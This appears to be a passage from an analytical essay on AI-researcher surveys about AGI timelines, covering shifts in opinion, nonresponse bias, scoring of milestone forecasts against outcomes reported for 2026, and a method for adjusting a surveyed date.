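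Researchers' opinions probably changed, though not necessarily because of evidence about particular abilities. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% year moved earlier by only 1.0 year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of those tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move earlier, but one year in ten is still a smaller change than 13 years in 37. Some of the drop may reflect a general impression that AI was moving fast.

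*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another possibility, that researchers tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. The 2023 answer of 24 years fits that pattern, but the earlier answers of 45 and 38 years do not.

Interviewing the same people again would settle much of this, but few surveys have done so. The 2019 survey included some people from AI Impacts' 2016 round. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, while the 2019 respondents as a whole gave 2060. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but anyone looking only at the overall figures would have concluded that nothing had changed.

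LEAP has a larger repeated sample. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the effect AI would have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among everyone who took part in both waves, 15% raised their rating and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The net change is small compared with individual changes in both directions. The institute hasn't yet asked the same people twice about AGI dates, so it can't say whether they would have given a date earlier or later than 2050 in 2025.

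The next AI Impacts survey, in December 2024, shows that researchers' forecasts don't always become more accurate over time. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem in 27 years, or by 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the date from the 2024 survey, which had over 1,000 respondents, at about 2054. The gap may be chance, since only about 250 people answered each such question in 2023. But even if it is, the forecast date hadn't moved closer, and AI seems to have solved one of these problems less than two years after the 2024 survey.

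Individual forecasters can at least explain why their forecasts changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The reasons include data on new models and a lower estimate of the length of task an AI would need to handle. Readers can dispute each of these reasons, which they can't do with the median answer from a survey of thousands of people.

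### Nonresponse and the worst case

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a 15% response rate, which one reader said made it hard to trust, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened it. AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one finished the survey.

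The team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women replied at 66% of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia at 84%. Because people who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner, the survey's date is slightly too late. If 40% of the people invited had studied in Asia, about 34% of the respondents would have, and correcting for this would bring the date forward by less than a year.

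These checks can't detect researchers who differ in opinion but not in gender or education. The closest test concerns risk. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else, so people with a strong interest in AI risk didn't produce that figure. This isn't direct evidence about dates, and the team couldn't weight its sample to match AI researchers' beliefs because no official figure for them exists.

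The bounds that Dominitz and Manski recommend for polls show how much this could matter. If 15% of people reply and half of them expect an event by a given year, respondents who expect it make up 7.5% of everyone invited. The other 85% might all disagree or all agree, so the true share lies between 7.5% and 92.5%. The same range applies to an average probability of 50%. (A rival survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts criticizes had a response rate of 4%, which gives a range of 2% to 98%.)

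The true share could be 7.5% only if everyone who expected the event replied, compared with about 8% of everyone else. No one has found a gap that large in a survey of this kind. Milder assumptions give much narrower ranges.

| Assumption about the 85% who did not reply | Share of all those invited who expect the event |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% to 92.5% |
| One side was twice as willing to reply as the other | 33% to 67% |
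| Their share is within 10 points of the respondents' | 41.5% to 58.5% |
| A tenth of them refused because they doubt it will happen, and the rest match the respondents | about 46% |

The second row uses a gap as large as the one in the Facebook vaccine survey. The last row is based on a very small informal poll by AI Impacts, which suggested that about 10% of those who didn't reply made that choice because of their opinions. The true figure is probably in the 40s or 50s, because the invitation gave people little reason to let their views on timing affect whether they replied, and the groups with lower response rates differed only modestly from the rest.

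If researchers who replied gave answers 10 points different from those who didn't, the date would change by about 4 years. The average for everyone invited would be 8.5 points away from 50%, and the 2023 curve rises 2 points a year, from 10% to 50% over 20 years. Changing the question moves the date by 17 years, so wording is a bigger problem for these surveys than response rates.

### Scoring the milestones

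Nobody can check the 2047 forecast yet, but some of the forecasts for the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey can already be checked. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once a well-funded lab could do it within a year if it chose to.

The largest miss was in mathematics. AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award. The survey used a Millennium Prize problem as its example of the hardest task on its list. Respondents expected that task to take AI 27 years, but it took three if the solution holds up. By October, Todd adds, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the survey's date of 2045 for theorems good enough for top journals was also about two decades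 too late.

The forecasts were closer for coding. The 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and could download and fine-tune a large language model on its own. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic, its maker, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own. *Handoff* concludes that these companies have almost fully handed over the execution of AI research to AI. A payment site is a small job by comparison, so both tasks were feasible by 2026 at the latest, about two years ahead of the forecast. Respondents also expected AI to need until 2042 to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, which now looks far too late.

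LEAP's experts had much more recent information, but they were also too slow.

| Milestone | Group and date forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a famous unsolved mathematics problem | AI Impacts 2023: 2050; AI Impacts 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, not yet formally validated |
| Publishing theorems in top journals | AI Impacts 2023: 2045 | 2026 |
| Building a payment site, fine-tuning a language model | AI Impacts 2023: by 2028 | By 2026 |
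| Scoring 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems | LEAP experts: end of 2030 | End of 2025 |
| Completing 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success | LEAP experts: end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The programming forecast failed soon after the survey closed, when GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The last row uses a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. It is the length, in hours of work by a human expert, of the software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

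The experts also thought AI would not complete 8-hour tasks until 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated in April that METR's measure was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, it would rise from 3.1 hours to 8 in about six months.

All of the misses in the table are in the same direction, partly because of how the forecasts are scored. At the end of 2026, a forecast of 2050 can turn out too late, but it can't turn out too early until 2050 has passed. If we score only the milestones already reached, we will mostly see forecasts that were too late, even if the survey as a whole was sound. A fair test would add up the probabilities that respondents gave for each task being achieved by 2026 and compare the total with the number actually achieved.

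Respondents were badly surprised by how soon the mathematics problem was solved, but the spread of their answers suggests they hadn't ruled it out. If the curve for that problem had the same shape as the one for high-level machine intelligence, they collectively gave it about a 6% chance of being solved within three years.

The AI Digest ran a survey on AI progress in 2025 that anyone could take. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey's combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Although AI capabilities have arrived sooner than experts predicted, Todd adds that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

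Todd picked which forecasts to score, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is not a neutral judge. But he also reports his own errors. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027, and thinks he went wrong by expecting progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace. Many survey respondents may have made the same mistake.

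### What the surveys are good for

AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, but they have no special training in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues admit, and experts in other fields have often forecast badly. The team argues that averages of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate, and that every policy on AI already depends on a guess about the future, stated or not. For example, a government that decides to do nothing before 2040 is assuming that advanced AI will arrive late.

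Averaging helps less than this suggests, because these researchers read the same papers and watched the same products launch. When progress sped up after 2024, almost all of them were too slow to predict it, much as economists have been with recessions. Surveying 2,778 researchers instead of 738 measures their opinions more precisely but doesn't better predict when the event will happen.

The wording effects are the strongest argument against taking the dates at face value. If changing the form of a question moves the answer from 2040 to 2057, a forecaster who quotes 2047 as an exact year claims more precision than the respondents' answers have. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the answer even more.

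The surveys are better as evidence of what researchers think than as forecasts. They show that some serious researchers worry about extinction from AI, which people could deny before the surveys existed, and that researchers disagree widely. The early part of the forecast can be more useful than the middle. In 2023 the average respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, which is enough to justify preparing for it even for someone who thinks the middle estimate of 2047 is about right.

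Unlike a one-off survey, a panel like LEAP asks the same people repeatedly, and many of its questions resolve within a year, so the institute can find out which members forecast well and give them more weight. Identifying the good forecasters will take several years of results, and skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to events decades away.

### Adjusting a surveyed date

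A forecaster who starts from the 2023 survey should use the whole curve instead of only the year when it reaches 50%. Two points, 10% after 4 years and 50% after 24, are enough for a rough version. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, passes through both if its standard deviation on the log scale is 1.4.

The next step is to adjust this curve for the time that has passed. It gave a 7% chance that machines able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people would exist by the end of 2026. They don't exist yet, and rescaling the remaining probability to total 100% moves the year when the chance reaches 50% from 2047 to 2050, without any change in the researchers' opinions.

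The next step corrects for the surveyed researchers' tendency to predict dates that are too late. One simple way is to halve every waiting time they predicted and mix the resulting curve with the original. The table gives the years by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Weight on the survey's own curve | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2035 | 2050 | 2090 |
| Half | 2032 | 2044 | 2074 |
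| None (all waits halved) | 2031 | 2039 | 2060 |

The middle row is a reasonable starting point, but the halving is a guess. The coding milestones took about 3 years instead of 5, which would justify a smaller correction, while the mathematics problem apparently took 3 years instead of 27, which would justify a far larger one. A computer can do all of these tasks without a body, but high-level machine intelligence also includes physical work such as wiring a new house, which the survey put 17 years away. A forecaster interested in LEAP's version of AGI, which leaves out physical work, has better grounds for a large shift.

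Even the half-and-half curve has a 42-year gap between its 25% and 75% points. That width allows for some disagreement and bias, but not for the possibility that the respondents and the forecaster misunderstand the problem in the same way, so it would be sensible to move 5 or 10 points of probability to each end. Anyone comparing two surveys should also check that the questions match before treating a difference in dates as new information.

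Primary forecasters can look up an average miss of 13 points because Senate and governor primaries produce many results every cycle. AI surveys have no comparable figure because high-level machine intelligence has not yet arrived. Only a few milestones have been reached, all in the same burst of progress, so their forecast errors are closely related. If the errors of any two milestones have a correlation of 0.8, ten milestones give a forecaster about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Correcting AI forecasts from these milestones is like correcting primary polls from a single primary, and Michigan's primary alone would have been a poor guide to Minnesota's a week later.

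Respondents to the 2023 survey gave most of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, so by 2033 forecasters should be able to count how many of them, including the physical tasks, became feasible on time. That would give a typical error for forecasts of up to a decade. Measuring the typical error for forecasts of 25 years or more will take much longer, and forecasters who need one sooner will have to use their judgment.
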